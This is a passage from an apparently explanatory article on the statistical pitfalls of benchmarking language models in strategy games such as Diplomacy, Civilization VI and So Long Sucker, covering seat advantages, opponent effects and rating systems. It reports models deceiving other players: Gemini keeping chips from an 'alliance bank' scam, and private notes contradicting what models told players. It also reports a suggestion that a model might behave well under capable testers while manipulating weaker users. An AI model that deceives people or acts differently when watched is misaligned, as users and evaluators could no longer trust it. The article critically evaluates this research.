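Duffy and colleagues noticed that the other players continued to rate o3 well even when it had a large army, while Kimi-K2 was less popular. They suspected that good relationships slow a player down by making it reluctant to take centers from its allies. To explore this, they ran the same benchmark without negotiation. In these "no-press" games, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points (*p* = 0.021), compared with 0.65 points (*p* = 0.79) in "full-press" games, which allow negotiation. They concluded that o3 performs significantly better than Kimi-K2 when "unconstrained by negotiated obligations". The AAAI-26 version of their paper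 repeats the comparison.

The claim is about whether the lead changes, so it requires a test of the difference between the two leads. The two *p* values come from separate tests of each lead. The first is evidence that o3 is better without negotiation, and the second means that the full-press games did not show which model is better.

o3's lead is 3.1 points in no-press games and 0.65 in full-press games, a difference of 2.45 points. The standard error of the full-press lead is about 2.5. The no-press lead has *p* = 0.021, which puts it 2.3 standard errors from zero, so its standard error is about 1.3. The standard error of the difference is therefore √(2.5² + 1.3²) ≈ 2.8, which is larger than the difference itself (*p* ≈ 0.38). The 95% interval runs from −3.0 to 7.9 points, so negotiation may remove most of a large lead for o3, make no difference, or even help it.

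*The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (Gelman and Stern, 2006) describes this common mistake. An earlier blog post by Gelman, *the difference* (2005), gives an example in which one experiment estimates an effect of 25 and another estimates 10, each with a standard error of 10, so only the first result is statistically significant. The difference between the estimates is 15, but its standard error is 14, so the two experiments may have measured the same effect.

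In the Diplomacy benchmark, scores also varied much more from game to game in full-press. Their standard deviation was nearly 8 points, compared with about 4 in no-press if that test also used 20 games per model. Even if o3 had led by 3.1 points in both tests, the full-press result would have had a *p* of 0.21, and a reader might still have concluded that o3's advantage disappears when players negotiate. If o3's true lead in full-press is 3.1 points, a test with 20 games per model has only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it.

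Even if o3's lead over Kimi-K2 reliably shrank when players could negotiate, that would not show that negotiation holds o3 back. Kimi-K2 might gain more from talking to other players, which would shrink the lead without lowering o3's own scores. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to compare each model's full-press scores with its own no-press scores.

### Three wins in 23 games of Civilization VI

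CivBench VI had even fewer outcomes. Andrews and colleagues counted only games that used the same version of the setup, reached a proper end and had a complete log. That gave them 19 games on Ground Control, the standard map, and four on Snowflake, which allows only military victory.

| Model | Wins on Ground Control | Wins on Snowflake |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 6 | not played |
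| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0 of 1 | not played |

Three wins in 23 games are too few to justify ranking Claude first and GPT-5.4 near the bottom. If the models were equally good and the wins fell on the games at random, a division at least as unusual as this one would occur 53% of the time (*p* = 0.530). Even if Claude had won all three, *p* would be 0.17. GPT-5.4's eight defeats are compatible with a true win rate as high as 31%, above the 25% that Claude achieved.

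Andrews and colleagues also compared the models on a finer measure than winning, each model's final score divided by the winner's score, and again found no reliable difference (*p* = 0.594). This ratio depends on the opponents as well as the model, so a Claude game that lasts until turn 326 against a strong Korea can end with a lower ratio than a GPT-5.4 game that a weaker rival wins on turn 230.

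The researchers then looked for measures that did separate the models, using the intraclass correlation with games grouped by model. Here a high value means that games by the same model resemble each other and differ from games by other models. Of 13 measures on Ground Control, the share of the map that a model had explored by turn 100 had the highest value, 0.717. The values for final score, number of cities and economic output were all near zero or negative. An estimate can be negative when the models' averages differ by less than chance variation between games would produce.

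Exploration may be more consistent because it depends mostly on a model's own habits, such as whether it sends out a scout early, while the final score also depends on wars and on how well the rivals do. Early measures are not always consistent, since the number of cities at turn 50 had an intraclass correlation of −0.22. The exploration result is tentative because its *p* value was 0.0065, and the lowest *p* value among 13 measures would be that small by chance up to about 8% of the time.

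Andrews and colleagues do not rank the models because there are few wins, the models played unequal numbers of games, and games by the same model differ about as much as the models do. They instead report patterns the models share, which do not depend on small differences between models. For example, the instructions recommended checking each rival's progress toward victory every 20 turns, but the models did so only every 30 to 75 turns.

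The paper's other main measure is whether models carried out the plans in their diaries within ten turns, with half credit for partial execution. Scores ranged from 48.2% for Claude to 65.8% for Gemini. The 142 plans are grouped within only 13 games, but the published intervals treat them as independent, as the paper notes, so the intervals are probably too narrow. If the intraclass correlation were 0.20, the 142 plans would provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The intervals overlap even without this correction, so the order of the models is uncertain.

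Researchers can also score progress during the game, as Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) do in CivBench V, their Civilization V benchmark. They consider a final win or loss too sparse a signal. Their group has far more games to work with, since it had already played 2,327 for *Vox Deorum* (2025).

Rates of behavior can be estimated precisely from far fewer games than outcomes can. *M3-BENCH* (2026) measures social behavior in games that mix cooperation with conflict, over 50 episodes for each pairing of model and opponent. For some of its behavior rates, the standard error falls below 1 percentage point after about 30 episodes, whereas a win rate near 50% would have a standard error of 9 points after 30 games. The ranking of models after 30 episodes also closely matched the ranking after 50, partly because the 50 include the first 30.

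Betrayal rates in Diplomacy are unlikely to settle so quickly. A standard error of 1 point after 30 games requires a model's betrayal rate to have a standard deviation of only about 5 points from game to game. If a model makes 50 promises per game and breaks half of them on average, the standard deviation will be about 7 points even if it breaks each promise independently of the others.

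## How the starting position shapes results

Playing more games averages out luck, but not any advantage that comes from the starting position. If one model always plays France and another always plays Italy, the difference between the two countries affects their results however many games they play. Records of human games show how large that difference is.

### How often each power wins

The table gives the share of games that each power won outright, according to three sources. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) compiled 156,468 human games to train a program. *The Statistician*, Burton's series of articles for Diplomacy players, counted full-press and no-press games separately. The third count comes from a webDiplomacy user's forum thread, *Is the Diplomacy Map Unbalanced?*

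| Power | Paquette and colleagues, 156,468 games | Burton, 4,516 full-press games | Burton, 4,262 no-press games | webDiplomacy thread, 37,831 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 4.3% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 6.8% |
| England | 4.6% | 6.5% | 7.3% | 7.9% |
| France | 6.1% | 7.5% | 13.2% | 9.5% |
| Germany | 5.3% | 6.4% | 9.8% | 7.9% |
| Italy | 3.6% | 4.6% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| Russia | 6.6% | 8.2% | 7.0% | 10.9% |
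| Turkey | 7.2% | 6.3% | 10.1% | 10.8% |

Italy won least often in every column. The best seat was Turkey, Russia or France, depending on the column, and won roughly twice as often as Italy.

Seats also differ in how safe they are. In the games that Paquette and colleagues collected, Austria was eliminated 48.1% of the time and France only 25.7%. Austria also had more eliminations than France in every year of tournament and league results listed in the World Diplomacy Database. England, France and Turkey, in the corners of the map, each shared in a draw in 43% to 44% of the Paquette games, compared with 33% to 37% for the other four powers. The Diplomatic Pouch's *Lies, Damn Lies and Diplomacy* found a wider gap in a smaller set of games.

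These figures depend on the players and the rules. France won 2.4 times as often as Italy without negotiation but only 1.6 times as often with it, and Burton concludes that communication evens out the players' chances. Russia is the only power that won more often with negotiation than without it. It can't be sure of taking any unowned center in the first year, so it has to negotiate for one.

The webDiplomacy user also looked at 295 high-stakes games, where the players were probably more experienced. Germany won the most games (14) and Italy the fewest (6). The sample is too small to rank the powers, since a spread at least this wide would appear about 70% of the time if all seven were equally likely to win.

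Weak opponents can also change which countries do best. In *What is the best country in bot games?*, one person reports 133 games against programs, with 12 wins as Turkey, 11 as Italy and 3 as Austria. Italy, which does worst in games between humans, was this player's second-best country. A table of human results may therefore not give the right correction for games between language models.

### When a good seat looks like skill

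Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, tested a program called DORA on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. They had noticed that France wins only about a third of games between equally strong programs, so they had DORA play top human players 13 times as each country. It scored 100% as Austria and 73% as France. If they had tested one copy of DORA only as Austria and another only as France, the two copies would have seemed quite different in strength.

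Playing more games makes this kind of mistake more convincing. Suppose two equally good players play no-press Diplomacy, one always as France and the other always as Italy, and they win at the rates Burton found for those countries. After about 220 games each, a standard test would have an 80% chance of showing a significantly higher win rate for France's player, even though the difference comes from the starting position rather than skill.

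In other games, the advantage may come from turn order. *LLMs as Agentic Cooperative Players in Multiplayer UNO* (2025) measured this in UNO by having simple programs play 10,000 games in each of several setups, and found that the first player won more often. *Adapting Rules of Official International Mahjong for Online Players* (2026) describes a competition between programs in which the ranking with fixed seats differed from the ranking after the players switched positions. Four players can sit in 24 orders, so a tournament that uses only one may rank the wrong player first.

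Turn order also affects some models more than others. *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games* (2025) compared each model's win rates when moving first and second. The difference was within five percentage points for most models, but Gemini-2-Flash's win rate was 13.2 points higher when it moved first, and ChatGPT-4o's was 21.7 points lower. Subtracting the average first-move advantage from every model's score would not correct the scores of these two models.

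### When geography looks like loyalty

The Diplomacy map also affects which allies a player can keep and still win. In a later article of the series, Burton describes a line that divides the 34 supply centers into 17 in the north and west and 17 in the south and east. Each half is easy to defend against the other. A player needs 18 centers to win, and usually gets them by taking nearly all of their own half and one or two centers beyond the line. England, France and Germany share the northern half, Italy, Austria and Turkey share the southern half, and Russia has home centers in both.

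In Diplomacy, winners tend to destroy their neighbors and spare distant powers. When Turkey won in the games Paquette and colleagues collected, Austria survived in 9% of games and England in 78%. When England won, Germany survived in 16% and Turkey in 80%. A model playing Turkey can keep every promise to England and still win, but it will probably have to turn on Austria.

Burton measures this for each pair of powers by comparing how often each power wins overall with how often it wins when the other survives. England won 7.0% of all games but 3.3% of those in which France survived, and France won 10.3% of all games but 3.2% of those in which England survived. The two drops add up to 10.8 percentage points, which is 62% of the two powers' combined win rate of 17.3%. For England and Austria the figure is −59%, because each won more often when the other survived.

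The figure is positive for nine of the 21 possible pairs, and these nine are called rival pairs here. Burton warns that it does not measure how well two powers can cooperate during a game. It also does not prove that a neighbor's survival prevents a win, because a player who is already winning has usually conquered the neighbor.

Starting position can distort a study of betrayal. Suppose a model takes one in five good opportunities to attack an ally, wherever it plays. If a seat with many borders offers ten such opportunities per game and a corner seat offers four, the model will betray an ally an average of 2.0 times per game in the first seat and 0.8 times in the second. A researcher who put two copies of this model in those seats would conclude that one copy was two and a half times as treacherous as the other.

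Counting betrayals per opportunity would remove this difference only if the opportunities were equally tempting. England gains more from breaking a pact with Germany, whose centers it usually needs, than from breaking one with Austria. The number of promises also varies by seat. Russia needs agreements just to get its first new unit, and Burton notes that players usually agree to keep out of many of the provinces around it. A model playing Russia may therefore make more promises in 1901 than it would as Turkey, and break more of them.

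Maps and victory rules can also affect how a model plays Civilization. The three wins in CivBench VI were all science victories, which a player can pursue in peace. On the Snowflake map, which allows only military victory, every neighbor is an eventual target. Andrews and colleagues warn that behavior may differ between maps. They also set a higher difficulty on Snowflake, so the lack of wins there can't be attributed to the map alone. Civilizations also have different special abilities, and one with strong early soldiers gives a model more reason to attack.

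### Fixing, rotating and correcting

The easiest remedy is to test every model in the same seat, as Duffy and colleagues did with France. Differences between seats then add no noise to the comparison and give no model an advantage. But the results apply only to that seat, and France is an unusually safe one. A model that plays France well might do badly as Austria, which faces three rivals from the start.

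Rotating each model through all the seats measures its average performance across them. Suppose scores in any one seat have a standard deviation of 7 points, about the same as o3's scores in the Diplomacy benchmark. Twenty-one games as France would then estimate the model's average score as France with a standard error of 1.5 points. Playing three games in each of the seven seats would estimate the average over all seats with the same standard error, as long as the analysis accounts for seat. However, the standard error for any single seat would rise to 4.0 points, and reducing it to 1.5 for every seat would take 147 games.

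*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) rotated the powers when a human expert played against three programs, with five games per power and 35 per program. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also balanced the seats in its three-player matches.

Assigning powers at random works only in large studies. Paquette and colleagues picked a program at random for each power in 1,378 games, and they acknowledge that their ratings ignore differences between the powers. Over that many games, each program will have played a similar mix of powers. In a study with 20 games per model, one model could easily play France five times and another only once.

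Researchers can also correct the scores afterward. In the 2020 study, the program averaged 26.6% in 116 games against people, and 26.9% after adjusting for the powers it had played. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) ranked people and programs with a rating that attempts to correct for the assigned power and the strength of the opponents. Such corrections are useful in tournaments where people come and go and nobody can enforce a rotation. They are less useful for measuring betrayal, because the human records include win rates for each power but no comparable rates of broken promises.

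### Seven models and seven powers

Suppose seven models, A to G, play each other. The simplest rotation moves every model one power to the right after each game:

| Game | Austria | England | France | Germany | Italy | Russia | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
| 2 | G | A | B | C | D | E | F |
| 3 | F | G | A | B | C | D | E |
| 4 | E | F | G | A | B | C | D |
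| 5 | D | E | F | G | A | B | C |
| 6 | C | D | E | F | G | A | B |
| 7 | B | C | D | E | F | G | A |

This is a cyclic Latin square, in which each model appears once in every row and once in every column. After seven games, every model has played every power once, so no model has had better starting positions than another.

The models' neighbors are far from balanced, however. Whenever A plays France, G plays England and B plays Germany. A and B hold one of Burton's rival pairs in four of the seven games (England and France, France and Germany, Russia and Turkey, Turkey and Austria). A and D do so only once, as Italy and Austria. If A attacks B more often than it attacks D, a researcher may conclude that A distrusts B, when A's starting positions gave it more reason to attack B. Repeating the same seven games makes the pattern clearer but doesn't show whether distrust or position caused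 it. The unbalanced neighbors can also skew the scores, since a model that often sits next to a weak player has an easier time.

Seven models can take the seven powers in 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040 ways. Playing all of them would balance the assignments completely, but 42 well-chosen games are enough to balance every pair of models. Suppose the models and the powers are each numbered from 0 to 6. Each game uses a different combination of *a*, from 1 to 6, and *b*, from 0 to 6, and model *m* plays the power whose number is the remainder when *am* + *b* is divided by 7. Across the 42 games, any two models occupy every possible pair of powers exactly once each way round.

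An easier method is to play in blocks of seven games. Each block is a Latin square, so every model plays every power once. The researcher shuffles the order of the powers and the models before building each block, so over many blocks each model borders every other model about equally often.

| Design | Games | Times each model plays each power | Games with A and B as rivals | Games with A and D as rivals |
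|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same cyclic square six times | 42 | 6 | 24 | 6 |
| Six shuffled squares | 42 | 6 | 18, give or take 3 | 18, give or take 3 |
| The 42 chosen games | 42 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| Every arrangement | 5,040 | 720 | 2,160 | 2,160 |

The shuffled version is more practical when a study might stop early, because it is fair on average after any number of complete blocks. The 42 chosen games are balanced only if all of them finish. Neither design fully balances groups of three, which matter if A and B tend to ally against C. Balancing them would take at least 210 games, one for each way of placing three particular models.

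### An example: SPIN-Bench

*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined how models cope as the number of players grows. The study divided the seven powers among two, three, four or five agents, and ran one game with negotiation and one without for each tested model in each setting. The table shows the games without negotiation.

| Agents | Powers of the tested model | Centers at the start | o1 at the end | GPT-4o at the end | GPT-4-turbo at the end |
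|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Italy, Russia, Turkey | 10 | 27 | 22 | 16 |
| 3 | Russia, Turkey | 7 | 20 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | Russia | 4 | 17 | 15 | 7 |
| 5 | Germany | 3 | 15 | 1 | 0 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that models do worse as the number of agents rises, making fewer successful attacks and gaining very few centers. But the tested model also started with fewer centers each time the number of agents rose. Judged by growth relative to its starting position, o1 did better with more agents, finishing with 2.7 times its starting centers in the setting with the fewest agents and five times in the setting with the most.

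GPT-4o dropped from 15 centers as Russia to 1 as Germany. When it played Germany, it also had a new neighbor in France, o1-preview, which had won faster than any other model in an earlier solo test. The number of agents changed too, so the drop could be due to any of these three changes, or to chance.

In the two-agent setting, GPT-4o also played against itself. The side playing Italy, Russia and Turkey started with 10 centers against 12 and finished with 22 of the 34. The same model played both sides, so a difference in skill between models can't explain the result.

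The comparison between games with and without negotiation is sounder, because the seats stay the same. With negotiation, o1 finished with fewer centers in all four settings, including a fall from 17 to 10 as Russia. The seat is unlikely to explain the drop, since human players win more often as Russia when they can negotiate. Still, four pairs of single games are weak evidence for Yao and colleagues' suggestion that negotiation harms o1's planning.

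The experiment could have isolated the effect of the number of agents by giving the tested model one power in every setting and dividing the other six among one, two, three or four opponents. Playing each of these four settings once from each of the seven powers would take 28 games per model without negotiation and another 28 with it. Shuffling which powers each opponent controls would keep the same opponent from always bordering the tested model.

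## How the other players shape a model's behavior

Rotating seats gives every model the same starting positions, but a model's results still depend on who plays the other seats. A model might break 40% of its promises to players who never retaliate but only 5% to players who always do. Both figures depend on the opponents as well as the model, so neither is the model's general betrayal rate.

### How opponents change the incentives

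A model has more to gain from betraying a weak player than a strong one. Suppose England can take two centers from its ally France if a surprise attack succeeds, and will lose one center if it fails, because France stops supporting it. If the chance of success is *p*, England gains 2*p* − (1 − *p*) centers on average, which is positive whenever *p* is above one third. The attack might have a 60% chance of success against a French player who leaves the coast undefended, for an expected gain of 0.8 centers, and a 20% chance against a careful one, for an expected loss of 0.4. A model that follows the single rule of attacking whenever it expects to gain will therefore always betray the weak ally and never the strong one.

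Trusting players also give a model more agreements to break. A model that breaks half of its agreements will break ten per game if the other players accept 20 of its offers, and two if they accept four. Its rate of broken agreements per game is five times higher with the trusting players, even though its rate per agreement is the same.

Copies of one model may cooperate unusually well, because they tend to propose similar plans and find each other's proposals reasonable. They may also share weaknesses. In the Diplomacy benchmark, six copies of Devstral-Small play against the focal model, so a lie that fools one will probably fool the others.

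Finally, a player who can't win may still decide who does, which board game players call kingmaking. Suppose France has 17 centers, England 15 and Turkey two. Turkey can let France win by leaving one center undefended, or help England hold France back. If France betrayed Turkey in 1903, Turkey may choose England out of revenge. If Turkey held no grudges, the same betrayal might have won France the game. How much a betrayal hurts the betrayer's chances therefore depends on the victim's temperament.

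Duffy and colleagues provide some direct evidence that models respond to their opponents. The models they studied in detail behaved consistently against similar opponents, but some changed strategy dramatically against stronger ones. They also tested how well models playing Turkey could win over hostile neighbors. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. But Mistral-Small played all the neighbors, and the researchers acknowledge that the ranking may reflect only what persuades that model.

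The goals of the group matter too. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 agents gather resources in a simulated settlement and talk freely. The agents deceived each other in 28.65% of messages when their goals were aligned, 21.65% when they competed and 19.31% when the group was mixed. Competing agents often stopped talking and hoarded resources instead of deceiving each other. Each agent's own goal changed along with the others' goals, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the other agents' goals. It does show that one model can deceive at different rates under the same rules.

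### The So Long Sucker experiment

An experiment with the game So Long Sucker shows that opponents can strongly affect a model's behavior and that these effects can easily mislead researchers. Mel Hausner, John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik invented the game in 1950. According to *So Long Sucker* (2024), a mathematical analysis of the game, Nash and Shubik wanted it to capture their belief that people are inherently selfish.

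Each of the four players starts with the same number of chips in their own color. They take turns placing a chip on a pile, and a player whose chip matches the one below it captures the pile. A player who runs out of chips drops out unless they can persuade another player to donate one. The last player left wins, even with no chips in hand.

An independent developer had language models play the game and published the results in January 2026 as *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*. A second write-up under the same title added games against people in February. In the first phase, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B played 146 games against each other over two days. The project's leaderboard, *SLS-Bench v1*, breaks down 73 of these games, exactly half, by the number of chips each player started with. Its percentages correspond to the following numbers of wins:

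| Model | 3 chips (43 games, about 17 turns) | 5 chips (20 games, about 37 turns) | 7 chips (10 games, about 55 turns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29 | 8 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Kimi K2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the February write-up, GPT-OSS won 67% of the short games, while Gemini won 70% of the long ones and GPT-OSS won 20%. In January, the developer had reported the same figures for the short games, but 90% for Gemini and 10% for GPT-OSS in the long ones. The February write-up doesn't explain the change. There were only ten long games, so Gemini's two figures differ by two wins.

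The reversal is probably not due to chance. Gemini won 4 of 43 short games and 7 of 10 long ones. If game length made no difference to Gemini, a gap at least that large would appear in about 2 of every 10,000 studies. The size of Gemini's advantage is much less certain, since the 95% interval for its win rate in long games runs from 35% to 93%. Yet the leaderboard's overall score gives long games 3.5 times the weight of short ones, so those ten games supply half of Gemini's 49.3 points. Swapping the two weights would put GPT-OSS first.

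The developer concludes that short tests underestimate a model's capacity for deception, because Gemini's manipulation works only over a longer game. But the opponents may have become weaker as the games became longer. A reader of *So Long Sucker*, the developer's forum post on the study, found that Kimi K2 kept losing track of who had which chips, and the developer agreed. A longer game gives such a player more to lose track of, so Gemini might win more often without being any more deceptive. The same reader objected that Gemini's three opponents offered little competition. The developer replied that running the models cost too much for a wider tournament.

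### Banks and rotations

In the games against other models, Gemini sometimes offered to hold a player's chips in an "alliance bank" and promised to return them later, then declared the bank closed and kept them. The developer counted 23 mentions of such banks. The software also gave the models a private notepad, and in 107 cases a model's notes contradicted what it told the other players. In one case, Gemini planned to eliminate Yellow while telling Yellow that they could both win.

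The developer then ran 16 mirror matches, in which four copies of Gemini played each other. The copies never mentioned an alliance bank and instead talked about a fair "rotation" of turns, which came up 377 times, compared with 12 in the mixed games. The developer also counted 237 "gaslighting phrases" from Gemini in the mixed games and almost none in the mirror matches. The write-up presents this as evidence that Gemini cooperates when it expects the same in return and exploits players it recognizes as weak. If so, an AI system might behave well when capable testers examine it but manipulate less capable users.

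The copies clearly talked differently about rotation, with about 24 mentions per game against fewer than one mention per ten games. The absence of alliance banks in mirror matches is weaker evidence. One scam can produce several mentions, so the 23 mentions may come from only a handful of games. If five of the 146 mixed games included a bank, and each copy in a mirror match was as likely to start one as Gemini was in a mixed game, there would still be about an 11% chance that none of the 16 mirror matches included one.

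The "gaslighting" count has a simpler explanation than adaptive honesty. The counted phrases include "look at the board" (89 times) and "you're hallucinating" (36 times), which may be accurate corrections when another player has lost track of the chips. When four copies of Gemini played each other, they may have had fewer mistakes to correct.

Four copies of one model will win about equally often whether they cooperate or constantly betray each other, unless the seats are unequal. The developer also contrasts the copies' even win rates, about 25% each, with Gemini's dominance of the mixed games, but even win rates are not evidence that the copies cooperated.

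It is also unclear whether the copies judged each other to be strong or simply repeated each other's suggestions until "rotation" became the common plan. A game between one copy of Gemini and three equally strong models from other companies would help separate these explanations. If the talk of rotation disappeared, similarity between the copies would be a better explanation than their strength.

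### When people joined the table

From January 19 to February 19, 2026, visitors to the project's website could play against three models. People won 535 of the 605 completed games, or 88.4%. Gemini 3 Flash, which had won 70% of the long games against models, won 3.7% against people. The developer concludes that AI deception works on other AIs but not yet on humans.

The 66-point drop exaggerates the decline in Gemini's performance. Three models shared the 11.6% of games that people lost, so the average model won 3.9% of the time, and Gemini did about as well as the others. Gemini's loss of its advantage over the other models is an important result, but most of the drop comes from playing against a much stronger opponent. The write-up doesn't give the number of chips in the human games. If those games were short, the result should be compared with Gemini's 9% win rate in short games against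 models.

No one measured whether people believed what Gemini told them. The developer instead attributes the human victories to the models attacking each other. When a model captured a pile, it targeted another model 86% of the time and the person 14%. While everyone was still in the game, each model had two other models and one person to choose from, so choosing at random would have given about 67% and 33%. The models did target the person less often than random choice would, but the difference is smaller than the 86% figure alone suggests.

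Human players attacked Kimi K2 about as often as they would have if they had picked models at random. They aimed 51% of their attacks at it, and it filled about 55% of the model seats in the games that the write-up lists by team, because more than a third of those games had three copies of it. The developer takes the 51% as a sign that some models draw attention to themselves, but Kimi K2's share of the seats could explain it.

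The results also varied from one team of models to another:

| Models at the table | Games | Games won by the person |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, Qwen3 32B | 5 | 60.0% |
| Three copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13 | 69.2% |
| Kimi K2, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B | 90 | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 | 226 | 87.6% |
| Three copies of Gemini 3 Flash | 25 | 88.0% |
| Three copies of Kimi K2 | 207 | 92.8% |

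These results are weak evidence for the developer's conclusion that mixed teams are harder to beat than teams of copies. The hardest team to beat played only five games, and people won three of them. Even if people would beat that team 88% of the time in the long run, they would win three or fewer of five games about 12% of the time. Three copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash were the second hardest team, and three copies of Gemini 3 Flash did as well as the mixed team above them. No one reports assigning the teams at random either, so stronger human players may have met some teams more often than others.

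The developer counted 6,047 sessions, of which 3,505 reached a first turn and only 605 were completed. People abandoned the other 2,900 games after starting them, 98% of them before any player was eliminated. The developer concludes that people don't quit when they are losing, but a player can be far behind or hopelessly confused long before anyone is eliminated. If people had finished the abandoned games and won half of them, their overall win rate would be 57% instead of 88%.

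Some visitors may have left because the software failed. On Hacker News, where the developer presented the project as *Which AI Lies Best?*, one visitor could not get past a request to donate a chip, a fault the developer fixed the same day. Another reported that a model holding only captured chips could not move, and others found that the models announced captures and then did something else. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that many people beat opponents that could not follow the game, so their wins are weak evidence about whether people can detect lies.

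Success against models may therefore be a poor guide to success against people. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* puts Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash in the top two places for Werewolf, a game of hidden roles and deception, but those rankings come from play against other models. In *Cooperate to Compete*, people also did better than the models, but they won 41.5% of their four-player games, far less than 88%. Whether people beat models, and by how much, depends on the people, the models, the game and the software.

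### What a rating assumes

Researchers often summarize results against many opponents in one number per model. The Bradley–Terry model gives each player a strength and assumes that a player with strength *a* beats one with strength *b* with probability

*a*/(*a* + *b*).

If A's strength is three times B's, A beats B 75% of the time. If B's strength is also three times C's, then A's is nine times C's, and the rating model can only predict that A beats C 90% of the time.

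Elo ratings, which chess made famous, use the same curve on a different scale. A player rated *R*_A should score

1/(1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

against a player rated *R*_B, so a lead of 200 points means an expected score of 76%. After each game, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was a surprise. If the most that can change hands is 20 points, the favorite in this example gains about 5 for winning and loses about 15 for losing.

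TrueSkill rates players in games with several players or teams. It describes each player's skill as a bell curve, with an average and an uncertainty that shrinks as the player completes more games. It assumes that each player performs somewhat above or below their skill in any one game, and that players finish in order of performance. After the game, it adjusts everyone's average according to how surprising the result was.

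All three systems assume that strength is transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. This assumption can easily fail in games with negotiation. Suppose A is a skilled liar, B is a reliable but trusting ally, and C ignores all messages. A beats B 70% of the time by deceiving it. B beats C 70% of the time because it can make deals with the other players and C can't. C beats A 70% of the time because lies have no effect on it.

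If each pair plays equally often, all three win half of their matches and receive the same rating. The ratings then predict that every match is even, which is wrong by 20 points in each case. Now suppose the organizers enter a second copy of one model, and the copies split their matches evenly:

| Models in the tournament | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50% | 50% | 50% |
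| A, B, C and a copy of A | 50% | 43% | 57% |
| A, B, C and a copy of B | 57% | 50% | 43% |
| A, B, C and a copy of C | 43% | 57% | 50% |

Model A finishes first if the organizers enter B twice and last if they enter C twice, even though no model plays differently. When B is entered twice, A's Elo rating is about 70 points higher than C's, which implies that A should beat C 60% of the time, but A wins only 30% of their matches. Playing more matches makes the ratings more precise without correcting this error. The same distortion can occur by accident when a tournament includes several closely related models from one company.

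Alliances break another assumption of TrueSkill, which treats players' performances in a game as independent. If France helps England win because copies of the same model are playing both, England's rating rises as though it had played better. The same happens when a losing player decides who wins.

Ratings from different pools of players can't be compared, even for the same system. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a competition in which 76 teams entered 944 agents in four games, including a three-player prisoner's dilemma and a hidden-role game called Secret Mafia. The competition used TrueSkill to rate agents in two divisions, one limited to open-weight models with fewer than nine billion parameters and the other open to any model. The team In2AI entered the same trained model in both and came first in each for overall performance on three of the games, but its rating was 34.2 in the restricted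 division and 38.0 in the open one.

In Secret Mafia, the best rating was 27.2 in the restricted division and 13.9 in the open one. The two divisions met different opponents, and many games contained rule errors, so these ratings do not show that the small models in the restricted division were better. The organizers treat comparisons between divisions as rough indications only. TrueSkill's uncertainty measures only how well a few dozen games have determined a player's place within one pool, so a player can have a very certain rating in one pool and a very different rating in another.

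### Treating opponents as a sample

A study that wants to describe how a model behaves with other models in general is drawing a sample of opponents, whether or not the researchers think of it that way. The variance formula for promises within games applies again, one level up. Call the players who fill the other seats a lineup. If a model's betrayal rate varies by σ²_lineup between lineups and by σ²_game between games with the same lineup, then after *g* games with each of *k* lineups the variance of its average rate is

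σ²_lineup/*k* + σ²_game/(*kg*).

Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points between lineups and 20 points between games with the same lineup:

| Lineups | Games with each | Total games | Standard error from games alone | Standard error including lineups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 4.5 points | 11.0 points |
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 1.4 points | 10.1 points |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 4.5 points | 6.3 points |
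| 20 | 1 | 20 | 4.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 1.4 points | 2.6 points |

With one lineup, playing ten times as many games barely reduces the error, because the first term of the formula stays at σ²_lineup. Twenty games against twenty lineups give a smaller error than 200 games against one. The study with 200 games would still appear far more precise, with a reported standard error of 1.4 points. Its data can't reveal the larger error, because measuring how much lineups differ requires more than one lineup.

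The two standard deviations are assumptions, and no study described so far has measured the first one for betrayal in a long game. Researchers could estimate it by playing several games with each of several lineups and comparing the averages. They would have to count six copies of Devstral-Small as one lineup, and they couldn't count a new seating order of the same three models as a new lineup.

Comparing two models against the same lineup partly solves the problem. If weak opponents raise both models' betrayal rates by 15 points, the difference between the models stays the same. But opponents often affect models differently. Gemini 3 Flash won seven of the ten long games against models and Qwen3 32B won none, yet against people Qwen3 won 9.4% of games and Gemini 3.7%. Even allowing for the differences between the two phases, nobody could have predicted the results against people from the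 results against models.

Suppose the part of the lineup effect that differs from model to model has a standard deviation of only 5 points. If two models each played 200 games against one lineup, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 7 points. A 10-point difference could then be well established for that lineup and still disappear against another.

### Choosing the opponents

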